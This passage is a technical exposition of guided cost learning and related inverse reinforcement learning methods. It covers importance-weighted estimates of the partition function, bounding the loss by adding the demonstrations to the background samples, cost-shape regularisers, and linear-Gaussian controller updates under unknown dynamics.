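where S is the cost of the path and λ is a constant that ties the control cost to the noise. The sum in the denominator runs over the set alone, and there is no division by q. Because the demonstrations are in the set, each one's probability is at most 1, so the likelihood has a ceiling and cannot grow without limit as the sampled likelihood did for B, C, C and D.

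After each fit, they solve for the trajectory that is optimal under the current cost, add it to the set and fit again. This guards against gaps that effective sample size does not detect. If the set is B, C, C and D and θ is positive, the optimal trajectory is A, and adding it changes the unweighted gradient from −1.25 to −0.34, much closer to the true −0.218. But each round requires solving a control problem. The added trajectory also comes from a solver rather than a random draw, so it has no sampling probability from which to compute a proper weight.

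Their test used a simulated point mass moving across a plane, with one demonstration and 50 noisy runs around it. The task was to recover six weights on known features, given the costs of control effort and of missing the target. The estimate improved over the rounds. They called the results preliminary and did not compare their method with others.

Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, developed the approach for robot arms. Their method requires only that each demonstration be better than nearby trajectories, which suits samples that all lie close to the demonstration. It also uses a penalty that discards unneeded features. They first learned a cost for choosing among the arm postures that hold the hand in the same place. They then learned a cost over whole trajectories, which a motion planner used for grasping and manipulation. They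 report that the method outperformed earlier algorithms in high-dimensional settings.

Without the division by q, an average over samples from q behaves as if the model were proportional to q(τ) exp(−c(τ)). This is the relative entropy model with the sampler as its baseline, so the cost describes how the expert differs from the sampler rather than the expert's behaviour as a whole. Suppose the sampler in the small example already imitated the expert and produced A, B, C and D with the fitted probabilities of 79%, 17%, 4% and 0.2%. Its mean feature would match that of the demonstrations at θ = 0, so an unweighted fit would assign zero cost to hitting the rim. Dividing by q recovers θ = 1.54 from the same samples. Finn and colleagues later tested leaving out the weights and found that it harms the fit.

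Sampling near the demonstrations also limits where the cost can be trusted. The background samples then include only small deviations from the expert's behaviour, so the cost is trained to penalise these but gets no training on larger errors, such as a peg approaching from the wrong side of the table.

The relative entropy and path-integral methods all learned costs that were weighted sums of hand-chosen features. With such a cost and a fixed set of samples, the sampled loss is convex, like the exact loss. The features also limit the damage a bad sample can do, because fitting can change only their weights. Much of the knowledge about the task was already in the features before fitting began, most plainly in the indicator for a ball in the cup.

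## Fitting a neural network cost

A weighted sum of features can describe an expert only if each feature counts for or against a state regardless of the others. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) uses a test problem, Objectworld, where this condition fails. Objectworld is a 32 by 32 grid with coloured objects scattered over it, and each cell's features are its distances to the nearest object of each colour. A cell within three steps of the first colour has a positive reward if it is also within two steps of the second, and a negative reward if it is not. No single weight on the distance to the first colour can be right, because its sign should depend on the distance to the second.

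Levine and colleagues modelled the reward as a *Gaussian process*, which in effect learns the reward at a set of reference states and interpolates between them. How strongly one state influences another depends on their similarity, β exp(−½ Σₖ Λₖ(xₖ − x′ₖ)²), where xₖ and x′ₖ are the values of feature k in the two states. The fit also sets the weights Λₖ, so a feature that makes no difference to the expert ends up with a weight near zero. With 16 or more demonstrations of eight steps each, the learned reward led to policies as good as those for the true reward, while the linear maximum entropy method did consistently worse. The drawback is computing time, because each step of the fit inverts a matrix with one row per reference state, and doubling the number of reference states makes the inversion take about eight times as long.

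*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network, whose running time after training does not depend on the number of demonstrations. On Objectworld, the network needed more demonstrations than the Gaussian process to do equally well. It did better on a second problem, Binaryworld, in which every cell is randomly blue or red and the features are the colours of the nine cells in a 3 by 3 neighbourhood. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. Two neighbourhoods that differ in one cell can therefore have opposite rewards, so the Gaussian process, which relies on similarity, did badly on any of the 512 possible patterns that were missing from its training data. The network learned something close to the counting rule. With convolutional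 layers, which apply the same small filter at every position, the network could also take the raw grid as input, but it then needed more demonstrations.

A less flexible reward can outperform a neural network. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rusu, Praturu and colleagues, 2026) used a reward equal to minus half the squared distance, measured in a curved space, between a state's features and one learned point. Fitted to 18 visitors' walks through a museum gallery, this 15-parameter reward predicted new walks better than a network with 1,601 parameters. The test set held only four walks, but the simple reward also beat the network on Objectworld.

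All three methods relied on small state spaces and known dynamics to compute the model's term in the gradient without sampling. Finn, Levine and Abbeel's guided cost learning was the first to train a neural network cost on trajectories sampled from a real robot.

### One gradient step

Training a network requires *backpropagation*, which starts with how much the loss changes per unit change in the network's output and works backwards to compute a gradient for every network weight. For the sampled loss, Finn and colleagues backpropagate 1/N for each of the N demonstrations and −w̄ⱼ for each background sample, where w̄ⱼ is the sample's normalised importance weight.

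In each training step, the network computes a cost for every state and action, and the costs along each trajectory add up to c(τ). The program computes log wⱼ = −c(τⱼ) − log q(τⱼ) for each sample, subtracts the largest of these values from all of them, exponentiates the results and normalises them. The subtraction doesn't change the normalised weights, but without it a trajectory with a cost of 1,000 would have a weight of exp(−1000), which ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds to zero. Backpropagation then uses the normalised weights to compute a gradient, and the optimiser takes a small step against it.

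In the four-trajectory example, the demonstrations A, A, A and B each get +0.25. The samples B, C, C and D get −0.560, −0.206, −0.206 and −0.028. The eight numbers always sum to zero, so adding the same constant to every trajectory's cost doesn't change the loss.

A trajectory's cost is a sum over time steps, so every step in a trajectory gets the same weight in the gradient. If a sampled trajectory moves the peg smoothly to the table and then jams it on the rim, the gradient raises the cost of the smooth part as much as that of the jam. The demonstrations also contain the smooth part, so they push its cost back down. States end up with a high cost when they are common in the heavily weighted samples and rare in the demonstrations. Wulfmeier and colleagues send the same kind of signal through their network for each state separately, using the difference between how often the expert visited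 the state and its expected visit frequency under the model.

Networks usually train on *minibatches*, small random subsets of the data. This works when the loss is a sum over examples, because the gradient from a random batch is correct on average. The log Ẑ term is not such a sum, since each sample's weight depends on the other samples in the batch. Finn and colleagues still draw a batch of demonstrations and a batch of samples at each step, normalise the weights within the batch, and report that this works.

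However, small batches increase the bias from normalising the weights. At θ = 1, the weighted mean feature of B, C, C and D is 1.50. Averaged over the six possible batches of two, it is 1.69, because a batch such as C and D gives nearly all of its weight to C, which has little weight when B is included. The average gradient becomes −1.44 instead of −1.25. Larger batches reduce this error, and they are practical when a robot has produced only a hundred or so trajectories.

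Using a neural network also removes the guarantee that every local minimum of the loss is a global one. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) proves a version of this guarantee for very wide networks. The proof relies on such networks being almost linear in their weights while the weights stay near their random starting values. The small networks used in robot experiments are not in this regime, and even a global minimum of the loss can give a poor cost function if the samples estimate the partition function badly.

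### Why the loss has no lower bound

Suppose the background samples do not include the demonstrations, and training lowers the network's cost for every demonstration by 10 without changing the samples' costs. The average cost of the demonstrations falls by 10 and Ẑ stays the same, so the loss falls by 10. Training can keep lowering the loss this way without limit. This cannot happen with the exact Z and a finite set of trajectories, because the sum includes the demonstrations and no probability can exceed one.

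Linear costs can have the same problem, as in the example with samples B, C, C and D, where θ grew without limit. But a linear cost can exploit a gap in the samples only if the gap lies in the right direction in feature space. A flexible network can nearly always exploit a gap, because it can give different costs to almost any two sets of distinct states. Making the cost non-negative does not help, since the network can keep the demonstrations' costs at zero and raise the samples' costs instead.

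Finn and colleagues found that the loss often became unbounded with small batches. They fixed this by adding the demonstrations in each batch to that batch's background samples. A reviewer for ICML, where the paper was published, wrote that it was unclear why this was needed. The paper gives no derivation, though it takes only a few lines to show that this bounds the loss.

Let M be the number of trajectories in the combined background set, N of which are the demonstrations, and let each have the same factor z in place of 1/q(τ). Dropping the other M − N samples can only lower the estimate, so

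Ẑ = (1/M) Σⱼ z exp(−c(τⱼ)) ≥ (z/M) Σ exp(−c(τᵢ)) over the demonstrations.

Write c̄ for the mean cost of the demonstrations. The exponential function is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average of exp(−c(τᵢ)) is at least exp(−c̄), which gives

Ẑ ≥ (Nz/M) exp(−c̄).

Taking logarithms and adding c̄ to both sides gives

L = c̄ + log Ẑ ≥ log(Nz/M).

Lowering the demonstrations' costs now raises log Ẑ enough to keep the loss above this bound. If the factors differ, the same argument gives a bound of log(N/M) plus the average of log zᵢ over the demonstrations. The demonstrations in the background set have to be the ones in the current batch, because with a different subset the network could lower the current batch's costs without raising log Ẑ.

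Adding the demonstrations A, A, A and B to the samples B, C, C and D makes M = 8. If all eight keep the factor z = 4 from the uniform sampler, the bound is log(4 · 4/8) = log 2, or 0.69, and θ stops at about 1.24 instead of growing without limit. But the uniform sampler did not produce the demonstrations, so this factor is wrong for the combined set. If the fit treats all eight as draws from an even mixture of the two sources, A gets a factor of 2, B gets 4, and C and D get 8, and θ stops at about 1.92. Neither estimate is very close to the true 1.54, but with many more trajectories the mixture factors would give 1.54 and the equal factors about 0.90.

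The mixture factors require the probability density of the demonstrations, which is unknown on a robot. Finn and colleagues estimate it by fitting a single Gaussian distribution to the demonstrated trajectories. They tested this on a simulated point mass, where they knew the true density. The learned behaviour's Kullback-Leibler divergence from the expert's, summed over 100 time steps, was 231 when the weights used the true density and 273 when they used the estimate. The difference is small, although a Gaussian suits a point mass better than an arm in contact with a table. *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (2016) gives a second reason for mixing in the demonstrations: they cover low-cost regions that the sampler may not have reached yet.

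The cure puts a lower bound on the loss but does not keep the costs finite. Suppose the network gives every demonstration a cost of 0 and every other sample a cost of g. With equal factors, the loss is

log(Nz/M) + log(1 + ((M − N)/N) exp(−g)).

The loss gets closer to the bound as g grows but never reaches it. With as many other samples as demonstrations, the loss is 0.007 above the bound at g = 5 and 0.00005 above it at g = 10. The gradient towards larger costs becomes very small, but no finite cost is optimal as long as the network can tell the two groups apart. Levine and colleagues had a related problem. The likelihood of their Gaussian process could rise to infinity as the kernel's parameters shrank to zero, so they needed an extra prior to prevent this.

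In *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025) limit the cost itself by clipping the network's output or passing it through a sigmoid, which maps any number into a fixed range. With the sampling density also bounded, the loss has a lower bound whether or not the samples include the demonstrations. They then replace the loss with an upper bound equal to the mean cost of the demonstrations minus the mean cost of the samples, plus a constant. This bound can be minimised one demonstration at a time, with a penalty on large changes in the network's weights.

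The simpler loss raises the cost of every sample equally, however bad the sample already is. The upper bound is also loose. If trajectory costs can vary over a range of 100 and the sampling density is constant, the bound can exceed the original loss by about 99. The support for the method therefore comes from its experiments. Over 12 runs per task, with the expert's reward scaled to 1, it averaged a reward of 0.68 on a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley, compared with 0.25 for guided cost learning. On a simulated running robot, it averaged 0.50, compared with −0.23. These averages cover all training episodes, so they measure the speed of learning as well as the final result. Every method also used the same planner to choose actions, although guided cost learning was not designed to work that way.

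### The 2016 network

The network that Finn and colleagues used is small. It takes in the state xₜ, passes it through one or two hidden layers of units that compute max(z, 0), and produces a list of learned features yₜ. The cost of a time step is

c(xₜ, uₜ) = ‖A yₜ + b‖² + w_u ‖uₜ‖²,

where uₜ is the vector of motor torques. Training sets A, b and the weights of the network. The engineer sets w_u, so the method does not learn the trade-off between effort and success.

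The first term is a squared distance that is zero wherever A yₜ equals −b. If the features were the peg's position and velocity, the cost could have its minimum with the peg at rest in the hole and grow quadratically in every direction from that point. The network changes this quadratic shape, for instance so that it curves around an obstacle. On the robot pouring task, a cost without the hidden layers was not expressive enough for the robot to learn the behaviour.

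For simulated peg insertion, the state consists of 26 numbers: seven joint angles, the positions of two points on the peg, and the velocities of all of these. The network has two hidden layers of 52 units and 100 features. The cost networks range from about 3,000 parameters for steering a point around obstacles in two dimensions to 16,000 for the peg. Twenty demonstrations of 100 time steps contain 2,000 states, so the peg network has eight parameters for every demonstrated state, and neighbouring states are nearly identical. Even so, one ICML reviewer objected to "deep" in the title because a network with two hidden layers is shallow, and doubted that the experiments showed the gradient would work in a larger one.

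With so few data, the network's initial weights matter. Finn and colleagues start the network as an identity function, so that the features initially contain the state itself. A unit that computes max(z, 0) outputs zero whenever z is negative, so the first layer contains each input twice, once with its sign flipped. An input of −3 becomes the pair (0, 3), and subtracting the second from the first gives back −3. All later layers start as identity matrices. This is why the hidden layers for the peg have 52 units, twice the 26 inputs. Training therefore begins with a cost that is close to a quadratic function of the state, and the cost becomes more complex only where fitting the data requires it. Finn and colleagues report that this improved how well the cost generalised, but give no figures.

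### Penalties on the shape of the cost

Earlier methods penalised large weights, which works for a linear cost because each weight multiplies one feature. In a neural network, the same change can have a large effect when made to one weight and none when made to another. Finn and colleagues found that penalising large weights was often insufficient, so they penalised the shape of the cost along a trajectory instead.

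One penalty applies to demonstrations and samples alike, and discourages sudden changes in slope:

g_lcr = Σₜ [(cₜ₊₁ − cₜ) − (cₜ − cₜ₋₁)]².

Here cₜ is the cost at time t, and "lcr" stands for local constant rate. If the costs at three successive steps are 5, 4 and 3, both differences are −1 and the penalty is 0. If they are 5, 4 and 1, the differences are −1 and −3, and the penalty is 4. A network that has memorised the demonstrations tends to produce a cost that jumps up and down between neighbouring states, which makes the penalty large. A smooth cost is also easier for a controller to minimise. Multiplying all costs by ten multiplies the penalty by a hundred, so the penalty usually limits growth in the scale of the costs, which the loss itself does not stop. The exception is a cost that changes at a constant rate, for which the penalty is zero at any scale.

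The other penalty applies only to demonstrations and suits tasks that consist of reaching a goal, where the expert should be making progress all the time. The paper prints it as

g_mono = Σₜ [max(0, cₜ − cₜ₋₁ − 1)]².

According to the accompanying text, this penalty encourages the cost to decrease strictly along a demonstration. But the printed formula is zero unless the cost rises by more than 1 in a single step, so a cost that rises by half a unit at every step incurs no penalty. Reversing the sign of the 1 would penalize any step where the cost doesn't fall by at least 1, which fits the text better. Anyone reimplementing the method has to choose between the two versions.

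| Costs at three successive steps | Slope-change penalty | Rise penalty as printed | Rise penalty with the sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4, 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 4, 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 5.5, 6 | 0 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 5, 8, 5 | 36 | 4 | 16 |

Both versions also depend on the scale of the cost, since a rise of 1 means little when costs are in the thousands. Neither suits tasks without steady progress, such as walking, where the same states recur in every cycle.

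Finn and colleagues tested the two penalties by removing one at a time in four settings of simulated reaching and peg insertion. They averaged the results over four runs on each of four initial conditions. Removing the slope-change penalty made performance significantly worse in all four settings, and removing the monotonic penalty made it worse in three. The slope-change result is fairly convincing because the effect was consistent and the arm failed to insert the peg without that penalty. But the tests covered only two simulated tasks and did not compare the penalties with other ways of smoothing a network.

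### Regularisers since 2016

Most newer methods train the cost as a classifier that separates demonstrations from the policy's own trajectories. This loss is closely related to the sampled one, and neither fixes the scale of the cost when the separation is perfect. The usual remedies limit how quickly the network's output can change with its input, rather than how it changes over time.

*Spectral normalisation* divides each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. In a network with max(z, 0) units, the costs of two states can then differ by at most the distance between the states. This limit holds everywhere, including in states that no trajectory has visited, whereas the slope-change penalty acts only along the recorded trajectories. It also bounds the sampled loss when the states lie in a limited region,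 because the costs of demonstrations and samples can then differ only by a limited amount. A *gradient penalty* restricts steepness less strictly, by adding a term to the loss that grows when the network is too steep at chosen inputs.

The evidence for these techniques is mostly practical experience. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) reports that spectral normalisation of the cost network appeared to improve stability and performance. A penalty on the squared weights appeared to help in the real-robot experiment but was not used in the simulations. The paper did not test all such choices for statistical significance. *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) combines spectral normalisation with *orthogonal initialisation*, which sets each layer's initial weights to a matrix that preserves vector lengths. With both, the method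 did not need a gradient penalty, whereas all the classifier-based methods it was compared with did.

*Understanding electricity consumption behaviour through Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses both of these and adds four more: *batch normalisation*, which rescales the inputs to each layer; *dropout*, which switches off random units during training; an upper limit on the size of each gradient; and a learning rate that rises slowly at the start. It also changes the loss so that the gradient becomes exactly zero once the outputs for demonstrations and policy samples are far enough apart, which removes the weak but persistent gradient towards larger costs. Because all these measures are used together, it is hard to say which of them matter.

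A limit on steepness can also be too tight. Finn and colleagues needed a logarithmic term in the true cost to generate precise demonstrations of peg insertion. This term makes the cost steep very close to the hole. A network that cannot become this steep would flatten the cost there unless the engineer rescaled its inputs or its output. Techniques that stabilise training may therefore reduce precision in tasks that require millimetre accuracy.

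### Costs learned from pixels

Finn and colleagues also tried to learn a cost directly from camera images, but failed. They concluded that the problem was too underdetermined and would probably need regularisers designed for images. Even a 64 by 64 pixel colour image contains 12,288 numbers, compared with 26 for the state of the peg task, so a network has many more ways to distinguish the demonstrations from the samples.

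A network can tell demonstrations from samples in many ways that have nothing to do with the task. When a person guides the arm by hand, for example, the person may be visible in the demonstrations but not in the robot's own runs. The network could then reach nearly the lowest possible loss by assigning a low cost to images with a human hand in them. The slope-change penalty would not prevent this, because the hand is there at every time step and the resulting cost is smooth. Finn and colleagues recognised that images differ greatly between demonstrations and samples, especially when a person guides the arm, and suggested using computer vision methods that make features from the two sources similar.

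For the pouring task, they avoided the problem by learning the visual features separately. They trained an *autoencoder*, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, on 3,000 images from 30 demonstrations. The inputs to the cost were the image positions and velocities of two learned points and the pose and velocity of the gripper. Training the cost never changed the visual features, so it could not make them pick out irrelevant differences in the images.

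A version of this idea has since made image-based costs work on real robots. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) learned rewards from 64-by-64-pixel images, with no pretrained networks and no record of the expert's actions. Their *encoder*, which turns an image into a short list of numbers, learns only to help predict the robot's next observation. The reward takes two successive encoded observations as input and is trained with a gradient penalty. When they also trained the encoder on the reward and value losses, the encoding collapsed in four of five runs, and total successes fell by more than half. During a collapse, the reward could not distinguish demonstrations from the robot's own data.

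With the separate encoder, a robot arm learned to pick up and place an object in under 40 minutes and succeeded in 82% of trials. A policy trained to copy the expert's actions reached 12%. On the easier task of pushing a block, the two policies reached 100% and 94%. These figures come from the best saved version of each policy, which an operator selected afterwards. The final version succeeded in only 68% of pick-and-place trials and 62% of pushing trials, so training is still unstable. The demonstrations show the robot itself, which makes the problem easier than learning from a video of a person. The method's loss compares the mean reward of the demonstrations with that of the robot's past experience and doesn't estimate a partition function, so it is closer to Ghanem and colleagues' simplified loss than to the weighted one.

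Other recent work builds more structure into the reward by hand. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pixels*, argue that reward models trained on images tend to memorise the appearance of the training scenes. They track 3D points on the gripper and the objects, and express their positions relative to the object. A language model then writes a short program that scores progress from these positions, and a numerical search sets the program's thresholds and coefficients. Rewards learned from five demonstrations each of inserting a peg, opening a box and unscrewing a bulb still worked without retraining when the position, camera angle or object changed.

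This is much better than the 2016 attempt on pixels, but the method also assumes that the robot receives a signal when it succeeds, which inverse optimal control normally doesn't need. The tracked points are in effect chosen features again, although choosing them now takes far less work. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise says that inferring rewards from robot observations is difficult without strong built-in assumptions or privileged information about the state.

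## Improving the sampler while the cost is learned

Shkurti points out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning (Part II)* that the best sampling distribution changes with every cost update. Guided cost learning therefore uses reinforcement learning to train its sampler on the current cost estimate.

### Why the best sampler moves

All importance weights are equal when the sampling distribution q is proportional to exp(−c(τ)), which makes it the maximum entropy model p itself. LLorente and Martino (2025), in *Optimality in importance sampling*, give a formula for the price of any other choice. With M draws, the variance of the estimated partition function is

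Var(Ẑ) = (Z²/M) · Σ (p(τ) − q(τ))² / q(τ).

The sum, called the chi-squared divergence, is zero only when q equals p. Because q is in the denominator, trajectories that are likely under the model but that the sampler rarely produces contribute the most.

In the four-trajectory example, a sampler that matches the model at θ = 1 still does well at θ = 1.54, where the divergence is only 0.09. But if a trajectory consists of 100 independent choices of this kind, the mismatch grows to 1.09¹⁰⁰, or roughly 5,000, and the effective size of a large sample from the old sampler is about one five-thousandth of its actual size. Under the milder criterion of Chatterjee and Diaconis, the old sampler needs about 180 runs, whereas an up-to-date sampler needs one. According to *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), their criterion averages the logarithms of the weights, so rare, very large weights count for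 less.

Any q that covers all the relevant trajectories can be used to estimate the same Z, so *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) treats the choice of q as arbitrary when it discusses guided cost learning. A better sampler only reduces the number of runs needed, but that reduction determines whether the method is usable on a robot.

The fit uses the gradient rather than Z, and the best sampler for the gradient differs slightly from the best one for Z. For a feature f whose mean under the model is f̄, Llorente and Martino show that the best sampler is proportional to |f(τ) − f̄| p(τ). At θ = 1, this sampler would draw trajectory C 22% of the time and D 7%, compared with 9% and 1% under the model, and would reduce the variance by about a third. It isn't practical for a neural network, because it depends on the unknown mean and differs for each of thousands of parameters,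 but it is a reason to keep the worse runs from early in training.

### Expected cost minus entropy

A reinforcement learning algorithm needs an objective, and "be proportional to exp(−c)" is not obviously one. Writing out the Kullback-Leibler divergence of q from the model turns it into one:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(τ) log q(τ) − Σ q(τ) log p(τ).

The first sum is minus the entropy of q, written H(q). Since log p(τ) = −c(τ) − log Z, the rest equals the expected cost plus log Z, so

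KL(q‖p) = E_q[c(τ)] − H(q) + log Z.

Because log Z does not depend on the sampler, we can minimise the sampler's divergence from the model without knowing Z, by minimising its expected cost minus its entropy. The table shows three samplers for the four trajectories at θ = 1.

| Sampler | Expected cost | Entropy | Cost minus entropy | Divergence from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.75 | 1.39 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
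| Always A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |
| The model itself | 0.47 | 0.89 | −0.42 | 0 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning minimises only the expected cost, so it would choose the sampler that always produces A. Always producing A is a sensible way to act, but it would make every estimate of Z 1 instead of 1.52.

When the sampler cannot match the model exactly, the direction of the KL divergence matters. Suppose an obstacle has routes of equally low cost on its left and right, and the sampler is a single Gaussian. A Gaussian on the left has twice the model's density there, so KL(q‖p) is only log 2, or 0.69. Samples from a Gaussian wide enough for both routes would often hit the obstacle, at a much higher cost, so minimising KL(q‖p) places the Gaussian on one side. The number of samples needed depends on the opposite divergence, KL(p‖q), which is very large for a one-sided sampler. Ẑ then comes out at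 about half of Z, even though the weights look even.

*A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* presents this preference for one side as an advantage because it leads to realistic behaviour instead of an average of incompatible options. It is an advantage for a robot that has to act, but it is a weakness when estimating Z, and the demonstrations in the background set compensate for it only if some of them take the other route.

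### The guided cost learning loop

The algorithm of Finn and colleagues runs as follows.

1. Choose an initial controller. It can explore at random around the starting state, or it can track the average demonstration, with more noise where the demonstrations differ more.
2. Run the controller a few times. In the simulated tasks, each round used five runs.
3. Add the new runs to a pool that contains all the earlier ones.
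4. Update the cost by gradient steps on batches of demonstrations and pooled runs.
5. Update the controller on the new cost, using the latest runs to estimate the dynamics.
6. Go back to step 2. After the last round, return both the cost and the controller.

Each run helps to estimate Z and provides data for improving the controller. The method needs no separate set of background samples. If the loop works perfectly, the cost explains the demonstrations and the controller reproduces their distribution, so the user gets a policy as well as a cost.

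Most older methods solve the control problem inside the cost-learning loop. For each candidate cost, they solve the whole control problem, compare the solution with the demonstrations and then adjust the cost. This is slow even with known dynamics, and with unknown dynamics the solver has to run trials on the robot. If fitting a cost took 200 gradient steps and each solution took 50 runs of five seconds, these methods would need 10,000 runs, or about 14 hours of motion. Guided cost learning can take all 200 steps using runs it has already collected. If it collected five runs in each of twenty rounds, it would need only 100.

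The sampler can be only partly optimised after each cost update because the importance weights correct for its mismatch with the current cost. Gleave and Toyer write that a few steps of reinforcement learning per update can be enough. In the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Finn shows a single policy step per reward update and describes this as updating the reward inside the policy optimisation.

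The weights cannot correct for regions that no controller has visited. Finn and colleagues also do not prove that alternating between cost and controller updates converges. Each cost update raises the cost of whatever the controller currently does too often, and the controller then moves away from that behavior. If both updates are large, the cost and the controller can keep changing in response to each other indefinitely. The main safeguard is a limit on how far the controller may move in one round.

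### Updating the controller under unknown dynamics

Step 5 uses a method from Levine and Abbeel (2014), in *Learning Neural Network Policies with Guided Policy Search under Unknown Dynamics*, which fits simple local models of the dynamics around the current behaviour and refits them in every round. The controller is *linear-Gaussian*, meaning that at time t it draws the action from a normal distribution whose mean depends linearly on the state:

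uₜ ~ N(Kₜxₜ + kₜ, Cₜ).

Each time step has its own gain Kₜ, offset kₜ and noise covariance Cₜ. The dynamics model has the same form, with the next state drawn from N(f_x xₜ + f_u uₜ, Fₜ) and separate coefficients for each step. It only has to be accurate near the robot's latest trajectories.

#### Fitting the local models

Fitting the dynamics at one time step is a linear regression from state and action to next state. The peg task has 26 state variables and seven torques, so ordinary regression needs at least 34 runs to determine the coefficients, but each round has only five.

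Levine and Abbeel supplement the samples at each time step with data from other time steps and earlier rounds. They collect all the triples (xₜ, uₜ, xₜ₊₁) and fit a *Gaussian mixture model*, which describes the data as a set of overlapping clusters. Five 100-step runs provide about 500 triples. Within a cluster, the dynamics are linear. One cluster might correspond to the arm moving freely and another to the peg sliding along the table. For each time step, the method finds which clusters the current samples belong to and uses the weighted mean and covariance of those clusters as a prior for the regression. This reduced the number of samples per round by a factor of four to eight, to well below the number of state variables.

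Contact makes the true dynamics discontinuous, which is a problem for methods that differentiate them. A regression instead averages over the runs that hit the table and those that missed it, weighted by how often each occurred, which gives a smooth model with extra noise.

#### The linear-quadratic step

With linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, the best controller has an exact solution. The algorithm approximates the learned cost by a quadratic around the current trajectory and works backwards from the last time step. Let V′ be the curvature of the cost still to come after the next state, and let subscripts on c denote second derivatives of the cost. Then

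Q_uu = c_uu + f_uᵀ V′ f_u

Q_ux = c_ux + f_uᵀ V′ f_x

Q_xx = c_xx + f_xᵀ V′ f_x

K = −Q_uu⁻¹ Q_ux,  C = Q_uu⁻¹,  V = Q_xx − Q_uxᵀ Q_uu⁻¹ Q_ux.

V becomes V′ for the step before, and a similar recursion for the slopes gives the offsets k.

For example, suppose a point at position x moves to x + u, and the cost is half of u² plus half of the squared final position. Then Q_uu = 2 and Q_ux = 1, so K = −½ and C = ½. The controller moves the point halfway to zero on average, with noise of variance ½. The remaining curvature is V = ½.

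The noise covariance Q_uu⁻¹ makes this controller a good sampler. Its actions vary little where a small change would raise the cost steeply, and a lot where the action hardly affects the cost. For the linear model and quadratic cost, the controller's distribution is exactly the one that minimises expected cost minus entropy. For a neural network cost and a real arm, it is an approximation, so the samples still need weights.

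The solution requires Q_uu to be positive definite, since a variance cannot be negative. Costs that curve downwards can violate this requirement. When that happens, Levine and Abbeel keep the new controller closer to the old one until Q_uu is positive definite. The 2016 network cost doesn't have this problem. Away from the points where its max(z, 0) units switch on or off, its features are linear in the state, so the squared distance curves upwards or is flat, and the torque penalty adds positive curvature for every action.

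#### Limiting the change per step

The backward pass can return a controller that behaves quite differently from the old one, in a region where the fitted dynamics are wrong. Levine and Abbeel therefore solve

minimise E_q[c(τ)]  subject to KL(q‖q̂) ≤ ε,

where q̂ is the previous trajectory distribution. The appendix of the guided cost learning paper prints "max" instead of "min" here. This must be a misprint, since c is a cost, and the papers from which the method comes print "min". Someone who implemented the printed version would train the controller to do whatever the learned cost penalises most.

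Attaching a multiplier η to the constraint turns the problem back into a linear-quadratic one, with the cost replaced by

c/η − log q̂(u | x).

The second term penalises actions that the old controller would rarely have taken. The algorithm solves this problem, compares the resulting divergence with ε, adjusts η and solves again. Levine, Wagener and Abbeel (2015), in *Learning Contact-Rich Manipulation Skills with Guided Policy Search*, report that three to five rounds are enough, and none requires new runs. Using this update with hand-written costs and no demonstrations, a robot learned to attach the wheels of a toy airplane and screw caps onto bottles after minutes of interaction.

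The 2015 paper also adjusts ε automatically. If the fitted model predicts that the cost will fall by P and it actually falls by A, the new limit is

ε′ = ε · P / (2(P − A)).

If the predicted fall in cost, P, is 10 and the actual fall, A, is 5, the limit stays the same. If A is 8, the limit is multiplied by 2.5, and if A is 0, it is halved. In guided cost learning, the cost function changes between rounds, so comparing the old cost before an update with the new cost after it would be meaningless. Finn and colleagues therefore measure both P and A with the preceding cost function, the one used to update the controller.

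In guided cost learning, the limit also keeps the controller from fully minimising the early cost estimates, which are poor and would lead it far from useful behaviour.

#### Adding the entropy term

For a given η, the solution to the constrained update is proportional to q̂(τ) exp(−c(τ)/η). Repeating the update on a fixed cost multiplies the distribution by another such exponential each time, so it shrinks onto the lowest-cost trajectory instead of producing samples from exp(−c). The limit on the step slows this down but doesn't prevent it.

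Subtracting the entropy in the objective changes the solution to

q(τ) ∝ q̂(τ)^(η/(1+η)) · exp(−c(τ)/(1+η)).

This update stops changing q exactly when q is proportional to exp(−c). In the linear-quadratic step, the cost becomes (c − η log q̂)/(1 + η), so the code needs only a small change. The next table shows how the probability of trajectory A changes at θ = 1, starting from a uniform sampler with η held at 1.

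| Updates | Without the entropy term | With the entropy term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 66% | 47% |
| 2 | 87% | 57% |
| 3 | 95% | 62% |
| 5 | 99% | 65% |
| Limit | 100% | 66% |

Without the entropy term, the sampler happens to match the model after one update and then moves past it.

Other planners can also serve as the sampler. *Learning Reward Models for Cooperative Trajectory Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a tree search to plan for several vehicles. It turns the planner into a sampler by selecting the final action at random, with probabilities based on the estimated values, so the sampling distribution changes whenever the reward model does.

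### Weighting runs from different controllers

After twenty rounds, the pool contains runs from twenty controllers. One could divide each run's weight by the density of the controller that produced it, and the estimate of Z would still be unbiased. Finn and colleagues instead use the average density over all the controllers, which they call a fusion distribution:

zⱼ = 1 / [(1/k) Σ q_κ(τⱼ)],

where the sum runs over the k controllers. The factor zⱼ takes the place of 1/q(τⱼ), so the full weight is zⱼ exp(−c(τⱼ)).

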